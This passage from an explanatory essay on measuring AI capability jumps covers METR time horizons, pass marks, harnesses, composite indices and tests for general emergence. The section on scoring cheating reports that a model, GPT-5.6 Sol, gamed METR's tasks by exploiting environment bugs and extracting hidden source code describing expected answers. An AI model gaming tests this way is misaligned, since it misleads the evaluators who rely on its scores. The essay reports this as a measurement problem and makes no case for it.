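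McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance at a range of token budgets and comparing model generations at the same budget. Most of their benchmarks used pass-or-fail scoring, though. Only The Last Ones and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gave partial credit.

### How reliable must a model be?

METR, a research nonprofit, expresses the abilities of AI systems as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, on which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model several times on each task, records success or failure, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*,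 gives the horizon for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. So the 50% and 80% horizons come from applying two success thresholds to the same curve.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, a gentle slope, so even on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, the model would succeed only about 60% of the time.

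The choice of pass mark also changed how Opus 4.5 compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had horizons of 2 hours 53 minutes at 50% and 32 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 67% longer at 50% but 16% shorter at 80%, although both comparisons used the same attempts.

METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected its fitting method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

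| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

At a 50% success rate, the big gain seems to come with Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is 2.4 times as long as its predecessor's, while Mythos Preview's is 45% longer than Opus 4.6's. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 gains only 43% over its predecessor, and Mythos Preview's horizon is 2.7 times as long as Opus 4.6's. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

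### Are the two pass marks really measuring different progress?

Part of this disagreement may be noise in the estimated slopes. A few failures on very easy tasks can make the fitted curve too flat, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

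METR also tried a version in which all models share the same slope. This makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so any gain looks equally large at both pass marks. The shared-slope version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than any of the alternatives, including curves with a separate slope for each model. This is a reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview made different kinds of jump. Other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by up to a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by up to a factor of about 2.

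The mix of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, most models' 50% horizons change by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays near 4.9 hours, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrinks from 2.4-fold to about 1.5-fold.

Most of the difference comes from a few AI research tasks in which a model must improve a program's performance. On one of them, success rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. METR found no sign of cheating or memorisation and suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this type of task. So the gain on these tasks may be real, but it accounts for much of what looks like a jump in general ability.

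An earlier change of tasks had made long-term progress look steeper. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected many of the old ones. The estimated 50% horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons therefore rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this accounted for little of the difference.

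Like the averages over easy and hard items discussed earlier, METR's curve can hide sharp changes on individual tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve mostly describes how many tasks of each length the model can complete.

### Deciding whether cheating counts

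An evaluator has to decide what counts as a success before it can apply a pass mark. METR (2026) faced this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

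| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Compared with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol made either no progress or a more than twentyfold jump, depending on how its cheating attempts are scored. None of the three ways to score them is clearly right. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

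METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It believes the model isn't far ahead of the best existing ones on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This suggests the jump to 270 hours is an artefact of the scoring, but doesn't establish that 11.3 hours is correct.

The problem affects other models too. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If cheating becomes more common from one generation to the next, an evaluator that misses it will overestimate the rate of progress.

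### The same model in two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that models have to work out as they go. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text.

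Changing the harness can distort a scaling curve as much as changing the metric, though it isn't a metric ablation, because the model plays the puzzles again and may act differently. The best scores before Astra were 0.5% in March 2026 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. The last step is about 33 points with Astra's score from the standard harness and about 70 with its other score. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. Progress over the six months was still very steep with that harness, so the choice of harness doesn't explain the whole rise.

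The 99.9% figure is still useful for judging what Astra can do with good supporting software. It doesn't show how much better Astra is than earlier models, which might also have improved with software designed for them. OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, distinguishes full completion from partial credit, but its published figures are for different models, so they don't extend this comparison to a second benchmark.

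### Does a combined index hide jumps?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, rises more steadily than scores on single benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. Between successive models, the index rose by roughly 9, 12 and 16 points a year. Progress has accelerated, but these four scores show no jump comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

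Epoch fits the index with a version of the item curves from test theory described earlier, using whole benchmarks in place of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch fits all these values together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the published ones. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they took overlap enough. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that GPT-5 scores 150.

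This method can account for a jump on one benchmark by giving that benchmark a high α. With an α of 1, capability must increase by 9.2 units for a score to rise from 1% to 99%, but with an α of 5, the same rise takes only 1.8 units. A benchmark can therefore go from almost impossible to almost solved while the index rises modestly.

Combining benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a new model's results would imply a gain of 1 unit on each of nine benchmarks and 6 units on a tenth. A simple average would give a gain of 1.5 units, and the exceptional result would largely disappear. (Epoch's fit is more complicated than an average, but it also looks for one capability value that suits all the results.)

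The method wouldn't necessarily smooth out a jump on most benchmarks at once. Each model has its own capability value, and the formula doesn't require that value to be close to the previous model's. If a new model improved by 6 units on all ten benchmarks, the index would rise by 6 units.

The steadier index is therefore some evidence against a recent jump across most of the benchmarks it covers, but it is little evidence about jumps in particular skills. It also can't correct for how the benchmarks are scored. If several benchmarks use the same strict pass-or-fail rule and have similar difficulty, their scores may rise together, and the fit will count this as a gain in capability.

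### Thousands of models on six benchmarks

Epoch's index tracks models by release date, but the 2022 claims were about scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used training compute instead. It combined published results for about 5,000 openly available models with more than 2,000 new evaluations. The six benchmarks covered following instructions (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), hard maths problems (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

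For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. They compared several shapes for this boundary, and a simple S-curve predicted later models about as well as a curve that could bend in several places. At 10^24 FLOPs, the estimated boundary was 83% on IFEval and 54% on MATH Level 5.

They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Two points is a large error here, because only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary, so an error of that size could mean that twice as many did. A boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The check also covered only amounts of compute that appeared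 in both groups, so it didn't test whether the curve could predict a jump at a larger scale.

Maths was the clearest exception. The researchers estimated that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods can thus produce a large gain at a fixed model size. Someone plotting only the newest models might attribute that gain to scale.

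A smooth boundary drawn through hundreds of models can hide abrupt differences between them, as an average over many seeds can. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at models before fine-tuning and other later training, larger ones often scored lower than smaller ones. They also kept each benchmark's usual metric, so they couldn't separate the effect of the scoring from changes in the models.

They reduced the six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, three of which accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. Only the first rose clearly with compute. This supports the idea of a common capability that improves with scale, which Epoch's index is based on. But that improvement could be gradual, so the result doesn't imply a sudden gain across many tasks.

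### What the published scores cannot settle

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can apply a different pass mark or curve. Changing what counts as success on a task is harder, because it requires the model's full outputs, and METR keeps most of its tasks private. A record of where each attempt at The Last Ones stopped would show whether the newer version of Mythos Preview improved a little on every step or a lot on one.

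Token probabilities would allow graded scoring, but they are easiest to use on tests with one correct answer. A long software or network task can be completed in many ways, so researchers would need to pick specific decisions within it and compare the probabilities that different models assign to the correct choice at each.

Developers would also have to disclose training compute. Zhang and colleagues could test their curve on closed frontier models only where the compute was known. Where it isn't known, a steep rise from one release to the next could reflect a tenfold increase in compute, a better training method or a sudden change at a particular scale. Release dates don't distinguish these explanations. Model names can also cover more than one version, and AISI measured a higher completion rate for a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name.

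## What results would show that a jump is general?

Scores on several benchmarks can rise steeply together because of a general change in the models, a common feature of the tests, or several unrelated causes. A metric-ablation suite can distinguish these explanations if its designers write down beforehand which results they would expect under each.

### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What happened | Result it predicts | Result that counts against it |
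|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | The models improved steadily, but a strict metric hid the early progress | The jump vanishes under suitable graded metrics, and its location shifts with answer length as calculated from the loss | The loss on the answers changes sharply at the same point |
| Too little resolution | Small models succeeded too rarely for the test to record it | More samples reveal steady progress in models that had scored zero | Success rates stay flat despite many more samples, then leap |
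| Shared measurement cause | The models learned a format that several tasks use | Tasks with that format jump together until the format changes | The jump remains in other formats |
| Real change on one task | The models learned something that only this task needs | The jump survives changes of metric, sample size and format, but other kinds of task don't share it | Other kinds of task jump at the same point |
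| General change | The models gained something that many tasks need | Jumps on different kinds of task survive all these changes and share a location, including in other model families and seeds | The jumps scatter when researchers repeat the training or test another family |

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others (2025) that found a real but narrow change. The models were trained on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times in training. The threshold also appeared in the validation loss, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create it. However, the result concerns only how models learn facts from one part of the training text.

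A general jump requires something that many tasks depend on. *From Approximation to Emergence* outlines a theoretical model in which an ability appears once enough of a neural network's learned regularities connect with each other. In a large random graph, the biggest connected group contains almost none of the points when they average fewer than one link each. It contains 58% of the points at an average of 1.5 links and 80% at an average of 2. If many tasks needed this group, steady learning could make them all possible at about the same time. The model does not show whether real language models learn this way.

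### A worked example with six tasks

The suite in the next table is invented. It has seven models, each ten times the size of the one before, so a jump can occur in any of six intervals.

| Task | Answer | Jump under pass-or-fail scoring | Jump under a graded metric | After one further change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding long numbers | 20 written digits | Models 4 to 5 | None (logarithm of the loss per digit) | With 4-digit answers, the jump moves to models 3 to 4 | Scoring artefact |
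| Writing short programs | About 50 tokens of code | Models 5 to 6 | Not tried, because many programs are correct | With 10,000 attempts per problem, steady progress from model 2 | Too little resolution |
| Science exam | One letter | Models 4 to 5 | Models 4 to 5 (margin over the best wrong option) | Without listed options, no jump | Shared measurement cause |
| History exam | One letter | Models 4 to 5 | Models 4 to 5 (margin) | Without listed options, no jump | Shared measurement cause |
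| Transliterating phonetic symbols | A written sentence | Models 4 to 5 | Models 4 to 5 (log-probability and largest token loss) | With single words, still models 4 to 5 | Real change on one task |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | None | None | None (difference in log-probability) | None needed | Steady progress |

Five tasks in the suite jump, four of them between models 4 and 5, which at first sight suggests a general change. If the five jumps were independent and equally likely to fall in any interval, four or more would fall in the same interval only about 2% of the time.

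The addition jump is the easiest to explain. Suppose that the loss per digit is 2.5 for model 2, about the same as for guessing, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 for models 3, 4 and 5. By the exact-match formula, those three models score 0%, 14% and 67% on 20-digit answers. On 4-digit answers, the same curve should appear one model earlier, because the answers are one-fifth as long and the loss per digit falls fivefold with each model. If models 3, 4 and 5 do score 14%, 67% and 92% on 4-digit answers, the formula has predicted both the jump and its shift.

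Repeated sampling removes the programming jump, and a change of format removes both exam jumps. Only the transliteration jump remains, so the results support a real change on only one task.

If one cell in the table were different, and the science exam still jumped between models 4 and 5 when the options were not listed, two tasks with different subjects and formats would share a jump that survived every test. A general change would then be a serious possibility. If the only change to the original table were instead that the cell for transliteration under graded metrics read "none", no jump would survive, and the suite would not support either kind of real change.

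### Count kinds of task, not datasets

If six jumps fell independently and uniformly over six intervals, the first could fall anywhere, and each of the other five would match it with probability 1/6. All six would therefore fall in the same interval with probability (1/6)^5, or 1 in 7,776. Any given pair would match with probability 1/6, which would not be surprising.

The smaller figure applies only if the tasks can jump separately. If all six require a letter from A to D, learning to answer with a letter can raise all six scores at once, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to six. If the six datasets form two kinds of task, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 6, or 1 in 36 if they form three.

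The intervals between models may also differ in width. If half of all jumps fell in one wide interval and the rest were spread evenly over the other five, six independent jumps would all fall in the same interval about once in 64 cases, and two would do so 30% of the time.

*Training on the Test Task* (2024) provides a real example of a shared measurement cause, the question format. It compared multiple-choice questions with a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the completion it gives the highest probability. On MMLU, the sharp rise between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs in the usual multiple-choice format remained under the Brier score, but scores rose more smoothly in the cloze format, even when accuracy was the metric. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally used the cloze format. When the researchers rewrote them as multiple-choice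 questions, sharp rises appeared there too and remained under the Brier score. Someone who changed only the metric would have classed all three jumps as real.

The shared cause can also be practice with a type of task. The same researchers trained older models on multiple-choice questions from other tests. After 64,000 examples, MMLU scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs instead of 10^22, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Practice on maths problems had a similar effect on GSM8K, where models write out their answers, so the use of answer letters can't be the whole explanation.

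Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal compute by more than 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Once every model had received the same practice on these kinds of task, there was no significant difference between newer and older models. Developers who add exam questions and maths problems to the training text of a new generation could therefore produce simultaneous jumps on both. Giving every model the same practice before testing helps to rule out this explanation.

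Varied datasets are hard to assemble, even with many benchmarks available. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least some of their scoring and 40.7% used only exact match. About 43% took material from existing benchmarks. Two datasets should count as different kinds only if they differ in required skill, answer format and question source. They should also have different metrics wherever the metric could explain the jump.

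### Can a real gain be limited to one format?

If a jump disappears when the format changes, the format alone may have produced it, or the model may have learned something it can use in only one format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 training checkpoints. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

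They counted a fact as available in a format once the average probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They considered the model competent in a format once a quarter of the facts were available in it. If the model used one store of facts for all formats, a fact available in one format should also be available in any other format in which the model was competent. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the fact was not yet available by the expected checkpoint.

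For the smaller model, changing the pass mark to 0.4 or 0.8 left this share close to half. The pass mark mattered more for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the share was 50.3% at the original mark but 33.5% at 0.8. In the smaller model's log-probabilities, which can be analysed without a pass mark, particular pairings of fact and format explained 23% of the variation at the end of training, beyond what the difficulty of the facts and formats explained.

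So the exam jumps in the invented suite might be real gains in retrieving facts for multiple-choice questions. These gains would not be general, but someone who needs a model to answer such questions would be wrong to dismiss them as artefacts.

Transfer between formats was also uneven. Facts that had appeared in a format where the model must produce the answer appeared on time in the other formats in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% for facts that had appeared in a format where it only chooses or judges. Both ranges exclude transfer to true-or-false statements, which the model learned late. A jump on written answers is therefore better evidence of a broad gain in knowledge than a jump on multiple-choice questions.

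### Do shared gains reflect one ability?

Psychologists have a similar problem when they infer intelligence or personality from test scores. They call a trait they cannot measure directly a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains two requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

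A suite can vary both the subject and the answer format by testing arithmetic and geography, each with written answers and with multiple-choice letters. If arithmetic scores jump in both formats and geography scores in neither, the models probably gained something specific to arithmetic. If only the two multiple-choice scores jump, the format is the likely cause. A jump on all four tests would fit a general change, although another shared feature, such as the wording of the instructions, could also cause it.

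High correlations between tasks do not by themselves show that a jump is general. Larger models do better at most things, so two unrelated abilities that both improve with size will produce correlated scores. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

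Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could account for many scores. A standard version produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for model size, not a general ability. A version that included size and assumed S-shaped curves gave three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first rose earliest and was most important for tasks such as counting objects. The second rose later and mattered for tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and helped them track shuffled objects. This looks more like several abilities appearing at different model sizes than one ability appearing across all tasks at once.

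But the S-shaped curves probably split the dominant factor, not the correction for size. When Kearns used the curves without including size, the three factors were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14%. The number of abilities an analysis finds can therefore depend on how it transforms the scores, much as a jump can depend on the metric. All 19 tasks also use multiple-choice scoring, so skill at that format could explain some of the remaining correlation.

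### Stronger tests of a general change

Correctly predicting a jump is better evidence that it is general than finding a pattern afterwards. Suppose researchers think that a change between models 4 and 5 affects every task that requires keeping track of several objects. They can choose an untested task of this type, with a new format, and predict which two models its score will jump between. If there are six intervals between models and a jump is equally likely in each, a guess would be right one time in six, and guesses on three separate kinds of task would all be right one time in 216. The researchers should also name tasks whose scores they expect not to jump, because a jump on every task could also come from a fault in the tests.

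Kearns made a related prediction by withholding each of the 19 tasks in turn. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to link it to those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%. His predictions had an average squared error of 1.16 on a transformed scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, and had lower error on all 19 tasks. An existing method that also uses scores on other tasks had an error of 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Scores on other tasks therefore add useful information to size, but Kearns did not predict where a jump would occur or change the format.

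The jump should also recur in another model family. Models in one family share data and design, so results from ten model sizes in that family are not ten independent confirmations. For this reason, *Training on the Test Task* treats each family as a group when calculating statistical uncertainty.

Fitting one smooth curve to many model families would blur together jumps that happen at different sizes in different families. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) fitted such curves to results from 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is evidence only against a jump at the same size in every family.

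Researchers should therefore align the families by pre-training loss as well as by size. If several tasks jump at the same loss in two families but at different sizes, the change probably depends on how well the models have learned to predict text. If they jump at the same size but at different losses, network capacity is a more likely cause. Du and colleagues' common loss threshold came from one series of models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers need to measure loss on the same text and in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per character. Even then, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and others (2025), who found that two models with the same perplexity differed greatly in emergent abilities.

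Varying the seed can show whether success on two tasks has a shared cause. Suppose researchers train 40 models at a size where half the runs succeed on transliteration and half on the science exam. If success on the two tasks is independent, about 10 runs should succeed on both and 10 on neither. If both depend on the same change, close to 20 runs should succeed on both and 20 on neither. Even ten runs can be informative. If exactly five succeed on each task and success is independent, the chance that they are the same five is 1 in 252.

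The most direct test is to intervene on a proposed internal cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for four things:

- a feature or circuit that predicts the ability
- loss of the ability when researchers disable that circuit
- recovery when they restore it
- a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold

If the change is general, transferring the circuit to an earlier checkpoint should improve all the tasks that jumped and hardly affect the others. The other tasks need checking because disabling something basic, such as the ability to read the prompt, would damage every task. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team listed have not been tested this way.

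An intervention can also provide evidence against a general cause. Elhelo and colleagues searched OLMo-2-7B for components that supported one fact in one format. When they disabled the components for countries' official languages, accuracy on that fact in that format fell by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. The result shows that format-specific components exist, but it does not rule out shared ones, because the search penalised components that affected anything else.

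### Hard cases

Graded metrics can give different results for the same models. Token edit distance counts mistakes, but it still treats each token as either right or wrong. Suppose that at each of twenty positions, one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a particular wrong token 0.50, and the next model swaps these probabilities. If both models always write their most probable token, the number of mistakes falls from twenty to zero, while the log-probability of the correct answer improves only from −16.0 to −13.9. The jump in this case comes from the threshold on each token.

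Metrics can also give different results because they give weight to different parts of an answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that different ways of learning from a prompt can operate on different tokens of the same task and emerge separately during training. Plotting the loss at each token position can reveal this separate emergence.

Finding a graded metric that removes the jump is not enough to rule out a general jump, because any series of rising scores becomes a straight line after a suitable rescaling. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 90% become 1, 2, 3 and 4 if researchers replace them with their ranks. Researchers therefore need a reason for their choice of metric other than how it makes the curve look. Rescaling can't turn a completely flat stretch into progress, so a long flat stretch in a precise graded score is harder to attribute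 to the metric than a steep rise.

A graded metric can miss the ability being tested. For example, a model that adds each column of two long numbers but never carries gets about half the digits right, because about half the columns receive a carry. Smaller models might approach that level gradually as they learn to add single digits, which would produce a smooth curve under edit distance even if carrying later appeared suddenly. A better metric would count only the digits in columns that receive a carry. A model that never carries scores 0% on these, and one that carries correctly scores 100%. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately, which would help here.

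A real change can be too small to detect. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions need a new ability, and a model's success rate on those questions rises from 0 to 50%. Its overall score rises by one point, less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for a score near 50%. Even to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two models near 50%, researchers need roughly 1,570 questions per model, if each model answers a separate random sample. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who report no jump should therefore state the smallest jump their suite could have detected.

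Choosing the suite after the jumps are known can make independent jumps look general. If 200 tasks had independent jumps spread evenly over six intervals, about 33 would fall between models 4 and 5. Someone could pick six of those tasks and report that the chance of all six jumping in the same interval was 1 in 7,776, even though the selection guaranteed that they would. Researchers can produce a similar effect less deliberately, because they tend to include tasks that are already famous for jumping.

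Test designers also need to define a jump in advance, because researchers disagree about the cut-off. Berti and colleagues criticise Schaeffer and his co-authors for requiring a breakthroughness score above 100, and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. They point out that results of 5, 10, 20 and 90% get a score of only 8.5, although most readers would probably call the last step a jump. Designers can also draw tasks at random from each kind, and keep some tasks unseen until they have published their predictions. If the jumps are already known, designers need new tasks to test whether the change is general, because the original tasks can only suggest that it is.
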